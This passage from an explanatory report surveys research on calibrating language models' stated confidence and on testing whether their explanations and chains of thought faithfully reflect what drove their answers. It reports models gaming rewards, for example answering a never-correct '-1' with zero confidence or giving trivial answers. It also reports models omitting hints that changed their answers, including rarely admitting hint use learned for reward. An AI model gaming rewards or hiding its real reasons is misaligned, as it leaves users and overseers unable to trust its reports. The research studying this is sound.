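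With those 1,000 checked questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on datasets like the ones it had trained on. Without the first stage, the same 1,000 questions gave 0.73. Using all 560,000 answer keys gave only 0.86. The checked answers helped most where the model was consistently wrong. On one set of questions that require chaining several facts, the first stage alone gave an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because the model's wrong answers agreed with one another about as often as its right ones. Adding the 1,000 checked questions raised this to 0.82.

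EliCal adds a small component that computes a confidence score from the network's internal state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. This timing is convenient for a system that must decide whether to look something up first. The assistant doesn't write the score in its answer, though, so a developer would still have to pass it on to the user.

### Putting confidence into the reward

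In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each question, each response receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the usual reward for correctness by subtracting a Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

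*R* = correct − (*q* − correct)²

A right answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of being right about the tomato plant. If it states 0.6, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 0.9, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, which averages 0.27. Overstating its confidence therefore lowers its average score by 0.09.

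If a model states confidence *q* in an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, its average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p*, so for any given answer the reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. The term *p*² grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and says so loses 0.24 on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence loses nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

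The type of penalty also matters. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. The table shows an honest model's average reward when a correct answer earns 1 point and the developer adds either a Brier penalty or a logarithmic one (using natural logarithms).

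| Chance of being right | Average reward with Brier penalty | Average reward with log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the Brier penalty, an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher expected reward. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets a lower expected reward than a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence. A larger bonus for correctness narrows the range in which this happens, but no finite bonus removes it, because when the chance of being right is close to zero, a small increase in that chance adds more to the expected penalty than to the expected bonus.

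Damani and colleagues built a game to test whether a model would avoid the confidence penalty by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The model was given up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to answer "−1", which was never correct, with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic penalty, Qwen2.5-7B answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was 0. The same model trained with the Brier penalty made real predictions and got 34.4% right.

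The game's instructions described the escape route, which made it easy to find. The HotpotQA instructions didn't, and a model trained there with the logarithmic penalty kept answering. It got 59.5% right with an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. The failure isn't inevitable, but the risk gives developers a reason to avoid adding an unbounded score to a correctness reward.

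For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, but they removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The model had to reason, answer, write what might be wrong with its answer, and then state a confidence. The table compares the result with correctness-only reinforcement learning, and with a separate model of the same size that rates the correctness-only model's answers. The unfamiliar tasks were six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and trivia.

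| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only plus separate rater | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

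RLCR barely reduced accuracy. The confidence of the model trained only for correctness gave no indication of which answers were right on either kind of task.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model was told to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so an instruction to reflect on possible mistakes is a poor substitute for training.

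RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids the failure from the game. The model first generates an answer, which is treated as fixed. It then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and only that number earns a reward. Since the reward can't affect the answer, training doesn't encourage the model to answer badly. The method also limits how close the scored confidence can get to 0 or 1, which keeps the penalty finite.

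This method lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model had mostly given scores of 8 or above.

It isn't clear whether training the answer and the confidence together works better than training the confidence alone. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained only for correctness and rewarded only its analysis and confidence. Its accuracy didn't fall, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that correctness-only training may leave a model in a poor state for learning calibration. But when Wang and colleagues compared RLCR with Rewarding Doubt on Qwen3-8B, the results were close. On eight sets of mathematics problems, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.82 and Rewarding Doubt 0.81. On eight other sets, Rewarding Doubt had the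 lower ECE, 0.24 compared with 0.31.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A developer can also reward good judgement about when to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, September 2025) proposes that graders remove the incentive to guess by telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and using it to score answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

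This penalty makes answering worthwhile exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience.

A fixed threshold teaches a model only to judge whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which also puts the threshold at 50%. When they later told the model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than after training that rewarded only correctness. They add that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions, and so stop learning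 to solve them.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance tried to train a single model to handle any threshold. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics problems, with a random threshold in each prompt, and graded the answers by OpenAI's rule. The model didn't learn to use the threshold. It refused more questions as training went on, but its refusal rate was about the same at every threshold. It refused some questions even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

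Their second approach removes the threshold from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence *q*. Software shows the answer if *q* is at least the user's threshold *t* and replaces it with "I don't know" otherwise. In training, the reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the penalty finite, Wu and colleagues rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. This doesn't change the best choice at any threshold.

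For a right answer, the thresholds below *q* contribute *q* × 1, and those above *q*, where the software abstains, contribute *q* − *q*². The total is 2*q* − *q*², which equals 1 − (1 − *q*)². For a wrong answer, the thresholds below *q* contribute −*q* and those above it again contribute *q* − *q*², for a total of −*q*². These totals equal the RLCR rewards. The Brier penalty is therefore also the right penalty for an assistant whose users are equally likely to hold any threshold.

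On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, this training raised the small model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.71, although it solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved only 40%. A model's ability to recognize which of its answers are right is therefore partly separate from its ability to produce right answers, and developers can train the former even in a model that is far from the strongest.

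### Low numbers that the model never tries

A reward can reinforce only what a model writes, and reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 0.5 before calibration training, as the previous section described. Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents rewards such as RLCR's from working fully, because the model learns only from its own current responses (on-policy training).

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right, but writes "95%" in 99 of 100 responses and "60%" in the other one. Writing "60%" earns more reward, but the model rarely does it. In a group of 32 responses, the number Damani and colleagues sampled for each question, there is a 72% chance that "60%" never appears. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected push towards any number is proportional to the probability of writing it. Here, the push towards "60%" is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model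 wrote the two numbers equally often.

This happened when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve during training, because the model was shifting between a few high confidence values that it used often, without learning which answers warranted them. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

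CalibSFT adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning so that the model starts with a wide range of confidence values. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target, which is the average of the success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 35 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.7, so the right responses get a target of 0.85 and the wrong ones get 0.35. The targets still average 0.7, so they remain accurate for the question as a whole, but the model also learns to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

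Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses are right or all are wrong, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. They also train the model to state low confidence after its wrong answers without training it to reproduce the reasoning that led to them.

The extra stage helped all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With RLCR, the average ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. The AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. Accuracy also rose slightly.

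CalibSFT is not enough without reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar subjects, CalibSFT alone made the model less overconfident, reducing ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but the model's confidence scores became less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. CalibSFT also requires sampling each question many times, which ConfTuner avoids.

### From numbers to words

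Training a model to state its confidence in numbers partly carries over to words. Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages and then asked it to express its uncertainty. It produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", which GPT-4o converted into percentages. The phrases had an average ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for stated numbers and 0.19 for an untrained model's phrases. The AUROC was about the same for phrases and numbers.

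Training a model directly to state its confidence in words loses some detail, because many answers of different quality get the same label. When Wang and colleagues had their model state its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", its AUROC on mathematics after both stages was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for percentages.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (RLMF), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence, and express that confidence in words only after training. They mainly pursue faithful calibration, so the main reward depends on how closely each number matches the agreement among the model's own sampled responses. Smaller rewards for accuracy and for matching confidence to correctness keep ordinary calibration from suffering.

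The method adds a new step in which the model, after writing a response, predicts what share of its sentence-level confidences are faithful. A perfect prediction earns a self-judgement score of 1. If the true share is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.5, the score is 1 − (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.91. Training multiplies the learning signal from responses with above-average faithfulness by 1 plus this score, so the model learns most from faithful responses that it also judged well. The theory is that a model that can tell how well it is doing also learns how to do better. The team reports gains of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

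In the last step, another language model rewrites the response, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges. On average, people preferred the resulting phrasing to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons. Separating the steps lets a developer adapt the wording for doctors or children without retraining the model. It also avoids a problem with training on words directly. A model trained that way may settle on one safe phrase and repeat it, because the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition. However, the user depends on the rewriting model to preserve the strength of each claim.

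Another approach trains a model's wording by its effect on a listener. In LACIE (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), one model answers a question and a second model, acting as the listener, rates how confident the answer sounds. Preference training then favours right answers that sound confident and wrong answers that sound unsure. The method treats tone, detail and hedging as signals of confidence, which a stated number leaves out. Li and colleagues point out that LACIE's labels depend on the listener model's judgement, which may be inaccurate. In their tests on Llama, LACIE reduced the average ECE of stated numbers from 0.28 to 0.24, a much smaller gain than ConfTuner's. But a test of stated numbers isn't a fair measure of a method designed for tone. It matters more whether the listener model's ratings match how confident the answers sound to people.

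Developers must also decide where in a response the confidence should appear. EliCal puts it before the answer, which saves the computation of answering a question the model is likely to get wrong. RLCR puts it at the end, where the model can take its reasoning into account. Guo and colleagues used training to add doubt flags in the middle of the reasoning. Such a flag could prompt a search or a fresh attempt before the model gives its final answer, but it doesn't show a user how likely that answer is to be right.

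A confidence signal given during reasoning may also lead users to look for a mistake in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues examined a component used in some kinds of reinforcement learning that estimates the model's chance of success as it writes. The estimate dropped when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred.

### Unmarked answers, long answers and new subjects

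All these methods except the agreement-based ones need a person or program to mark the answers, so the experiments use trivia, multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Marking is imperfect even for these. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if its words overlapped enough with those in the key. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker could destabilise training. A model trained this way learns how likely the checker is to accept its answer. There may be no way to mark an answer about the tomato plant unless the gardener reports back weeks later.

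Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest using another language model as the judge. That would extend training to many more questions, but a judge that shares the assistant's misconceptions would reward the assistant for being confident about those misconceptions. Training on agreement doesn't need a judge, but it has the same weakness, as EliCal's first stage showed on questions that the model consistently got wrong.

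Long answers add another difficulty, because one response may contain 20 claims of very different quality, which a single number can't describe. Bani-Harouni and colleagues partly addressed this with questions that have several correct answers, each needing its own confidence. Their training reduced the ECE on these questions from 0.53 to 0.08, but the AUROC reached only 0.69. A list of short answers is also much easier to mark than an essay.

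Wu and colleagues had their model divide a mathematical solution into steps and state a confidence for each. They could check only the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number before computing the reward. Taking the lowest confidence works better than multiplying them all, which seems natural because a solution is right only if every step is. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be accurate for a bad solution even though every step sounds fairly reliable. When the lowest confidence is used, the model can reach 11% only by giving some step 11%, and it does best to choose the step most likely to be wrong.

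When the reward used the lowest confidence number given for any step, the AUROC for individual steps on BeyondAIME rose from 0.62 to 0.79, based on GPT-5's judgments of whether each step was right. Multiplying the numbers gave 0.74. Confidence in individual steps was still too high, with a calibration error of 0.26. Using the lowest number also assumes that a single wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. That is true of a proof, but in a gardening guide, a wrong claim about watering doesn't affect the advice about pruning.

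Finally, calibration gets worse on tasks unlike those used in training. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks. When Damani and colleagues asked the model the same HotpotQA question many times, its confidence in the different answers added up to about 100%, as it should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar tasks, the total was often higher, so the model was giving high confidence to contradictory answers. Rewarding Doubt, trained on trivia, reduced the ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11 but left it near 0.29 on common-sense questions. Its AUROC was about 0.65 on both, compared with 0.86 on trivia.

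Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but its AUROC on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions also rose, from 0.56 to 0.70. They accurately describe its calibration on those questions as comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, but both were poorly calibrated, with errors of about 0.45. The small model got only 6% of the questions right, so an error of that size suggests that its average stated confidence was around 50%.

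Confidence that the model writes itself seems to transfer better than confidence from a separate component. A probe trained by Bani-Harouni and colleagues was as well calibrated as their method on trivia, but on medical questions its expected calibration error was 0.21, nearly twice that of their method. The running estimate that Wu and colleagues examined had the lowest calibration error of any method on BeyondAIME, 0.06, but on SimpleQA its error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for written confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model that rates its own answers can use the same internal representations for answering and rating, and that its confidence has to keep adjusting as its accuracy improves during training.

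The training material also matters. Ni and colleagues tested EliCal on multiple-choice exam questions, which are quite different from the open questions it was trained on. EliCal separated right answers from wrong ones better than a model trained only on checked answers, even when that model had all 560,000 of them. Learning first to predict how consistent its own answers are seems to have given the model an ability that depends less on the subjects it was trained on.

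## Are the reasons an assistant gives the ones that produced its answer?

Developers can check an assistant's stated confidence against an answer key, but they have no such record of what led the assistant to its answer. Researchers therefore test the stated reasons by changing something, such as a detail in the question, and checking whether the answer changes as those reasons would suggest.

An explanation can be unfaithful in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites factors that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits factors that did. In one example, a model compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man with a compassionate personality and a 26-year-old woman who is good at solving problems. The model favoured the woman by 74% to 26%. If her age or sex influenced this result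 but the explanation mentions only her skills, an employer could not detect the bias from it, even if her skills also counted.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and the answer may also include an explanation. Reasons that appear in one may be missing from the other.

### Cue tests

In a cue test, a researcher adds a hint to the question and checks whether the assistant's stated reasons mention it. For example, the researcher could ask about the yellow leaves with and without the gardener's remark about owning a bag of nitrogen fertiliser. If the assistant blames a fungus without the remark and nitrogen with it, the remark probably changed the answer, and an explanation that mentions only the old leaves is incomplete.

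In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading patterns to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers followed the patterns, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning. Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more to earn reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

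Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. In the 10,276 cases where the answer switched to that option, a judge model checked whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size explained little of the difference, and the kind of hint mattered more.

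| Content of the hint | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

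The table omits a hint that moved the target option to first place, because it changed only 186 answers. Models acknowledged improper sources of information more often than social pressure. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher counts. Young's second method accepted any typical phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judges. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for the stricter judge, and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9%. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without showing that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's,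 perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, so brevity may explain part of this gap. The reasoning is also an incomplete record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study that probed models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early but continue to write reasoning.

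Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. A network's computation is spread over many parts, and a few sentences can describe only some of it. At least 80% of the explanations from their three small models failed the cue test. They then drew more explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it was close to 90% for a Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models. For hints placed in tags or visual marks, drawing more explanations barely raised the chance of a mention.

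The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a user normally gets one explanation, and a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. In Anthropic's experiment, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

Zaman and Srivastava's stronger finding is that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The remark about fertiliser might lead an assistant to write more about old leaves, and that text might then lead it to blame nitrogen. The argument about leaves would have helped produce the answer, not just justified it afterwards. But the gardener still wouldn't know why the assistant concentrated on that argument.

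### Intervention tests

A cue test can reveal a factor that an explanation leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the factors the explanation names affected the answer. To test a stated reason, researchers change or remove it, for example by telling the assistant that the new leaves yellowed first, and check whether the answer changes.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this with three Claude models, one Gemini model and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model read 18 details about a client, such as age, assets and financial goals. It chose one of 13 financial advisors and named the three details that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one detail at a time to a very different value, and counted the detail as necessary if the choice often changed. They also blanked out every detail except one, and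 counted the remaining detail as sufficient if the choice usually stayed the same.

The order in which models listed their three factors correlated only weakly with the factors' measured influence, averaging about 0.35 on both measures. In about 58% of responses, at least one unnamed detail had more influence than the weakest of the three named ones. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed details with the weakest of three named ones, and each score came from only three trials. But across all clients, how often models named a detail correlated strongly (0.90) with how often changing it changed the choice, so the explanations described the models' general habits better than their individual decisions.

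In a second task, models rated how risky a prompt was. Their explanations did better, with an unnamed factor outscoring a named one in 26% of responses on necessity and 9% on sufficiency. But each prompt contained only three or four risky passages, so explanations rarely left more than one unnamed. Models were most likely to name attempts to bypass safety rules, even though openly harmful requests affected the rating more. A reviewer reading these explanations could easily misjudge what the system responds to.

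More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% with high reasoning effort. Its ranking of the factors didn't improve as steadily.

Removing one reason at a time can also mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when several reasons are each enough, no single one is necessary. Suppose the gardener reports both the yellow old leaves and a soil test showing a nitrogen shortage. The assistant may keep its diagnosis when either one is removed, although both supported it. A sufficiency test handles this case better.

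Another kind of intervention adds a fact that is missing according to the model's stated reason. In Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, the model answered questions about films and people by choosing among several candidates, each with a short profile, and gave a reason for rejecting one of the others. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall*, and its stated reason was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile didn't change the choice. The added sentence was false, but this didn't matter for the test because the stated reason was only that the profile lacked the information.

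In about 380 such cases with three small open models, the named fact moved the choice to the rejected option 25 times when the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened 7 times, and in all the other cases the two sentences had the same effect. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it wasn't statistically reliable for three other models, or for the original three when they had six options.

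Rastogi's clearest result comes from tests with six options. The same irrelevant sentence was more likely to draw the model to an option it had rejected than to one it hadn't mentioned (36 cases against 9). The rejected option is often the model's second choice, so almost any edit to that option's profile may change the answer. An experiment without an irrelevant sentence as a control would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the stated reason.

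About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile did contain the fact described as missing. These complaints can't justify the choice, although a misreading of the profile could still have influenced it.

Researchers can also interfere with the chain of thought itself. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four common methods: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably didn't need it. Another method is to train the model to forget the knowledge used in one step and then ask the question again.

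These four tests often disagree. Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one of the tests and checked whether their scores on the others rose too. Those scores rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, which is less often than they should if the tests all measured the same property.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked the tests against cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. They edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good test should score the explanation that mentions Berlin higher than the one that mentions London. Random scoring would do this half the time.

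None of the seven tests beat chance on all four tasks with both main models. The paraphrasing test did best, beating chance in five of eight comparisons. No test reliably beat chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The models were fairly small, and on one task the edits often failed, so the result for that task is weaker evidence against the tests. Still, a low score on one of these tests is weak evidence that a particular explanation is unfaithful.

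### Prediction tests

If an explanation describes how a model makes decisions, it should help someone predict the model's other decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the judgement and guesses what the first model will say about another patient, who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers took the second patient from real data, because invented combinations of symptoms may be medically impossible.

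The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third of the errors. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations from every model raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. For Qwen3-32B, explanations removed 36% of the errors, and even a perfect predictor could have removed only 78%.

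This is the strongest result in favour of self-explanations, but it doesn't show that most of the benefit comes from self-knowledge. The team replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes removed 28% to 33% of the errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations, so they provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Perhaps any sensible explanation helps, or models from different families weigh the details of a case similarly. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that they contain a little information that an outsider would lack.

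Some explanations also mislead, which the average doesn't show. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which a reader would not have expected from the stated principle. Explanations removed only 6% of prediction errors on such moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

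Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both people and models as predictors. Participants saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, such as one asking about a sports car instead of a car. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models. The average gain depended on the predictor model, at about 31 percentage points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one, and on how the researchers altered the question. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it.

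Part of the weaker model's gain may come from making more predictions rather than from better understanding. The model could decline to predict an answer when it had too little information, and explanations may have led it to decline less often. Without them, it predicted only 41% of the answers correctly on one set of questions, which is worse than guessing yes or no at random.

### Can faithfulness be measured?

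Models' explanations help others predict their behaviour, but they often omit a hint that decided the answer. Szeider found that models' reports of strain changed with the wording of a useless tool. This effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were told to base their ratings only on progress with the task. But those ratings describe a supposed internal state rather than explain an answer, so a model might report its own strain badly and still describe accurately which symptoms affected its diagnosis.

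Cue tests and prediction tests can also both give correct results about the same model. Suppose a model usually diagnoses heart disease from age and chest pain, and gives those as its reasons. Its explanation will help someone predict its next diagnosis. If a senior doctor's remark then changes its diagnosis of one patient, the same explanation will be incomplete for that patient. A prediction test on ordinary cases won't reveal this, because those cases contain no such remark. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that good results from situations where a model has no reason to conceal anything may not carry over to situations where it does.

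*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods are unsuitable for measuring the faithfulness of self-explanations. These methods come from research on simpler classifiers and depend on three assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and explanations each time it is asked the same question, so a single run is weak evidence of faithfulness. Another is that a model treats similar inputs similarly unless its reasoning changes. But a missing comma can change a language model's answer, so editing the stated reason might change the answer only because the wording changed.

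The third assumption is that parts of the input contribute separately, so that a researcher can remove one and measure its effect. But a language model can ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still call a review positive after someone deletes every positive word. Edited text can also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or contain patterns the model can exploit to pass the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model has any access to the process that produced its answer.

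However, a well-designed comparison can allow for much of this. Rastogi asked each question again without any edit, and the choice never changed in 1,264 repeats, so random variation couldn't explain the switches. The irrelevant sentence showed how much editing alone affected the model's choices. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the predictor had to guess the model's answer for the same second patient with and without the explanation. Inconsistent answers and sensitivity to wording make both predictions harder, but they don't explain why the explanation helps. Using real patient records avoids unnatural edits, and changing two details at once works even if their effects aren't separate.

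The small advantage of a model's own explanations in prediction tests is also evidence against the claim that the model has no access to its own decision process. Herrewijnen and colleagues set these tests aside in a footnote because they consider them rooted in the ideas of faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't address this evidence in detail.

Part of their objection still holds. A prediction test shows that explanations are informative on average, and mostly for yes-or-no decisions about tabular data. It can't establish that the reason given to a particular user produced the answer that user received. An explanation might also predict behaviour well by naming something that merely accompanies the real cause.

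Mayne and colleagues object that cue tests have less to measure in better models, which fall for planted hints less often. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was faithful. The open models in Young's experiment still followed hints often enough to test, switching to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of trials on average.

### Cited sources

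An assistant that searches the web or a set of documents often cites a source for each sentence. The source may not exist, it may not support the sentence, or it may support the sentence without having influenced it.

Early assistants often invented sources. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Walters and Wilder that 55% of the citations written by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those written by GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. Both models are several generations old, and an assistant that can cite only documents it has just retrieved has less opportunity to invent sources.

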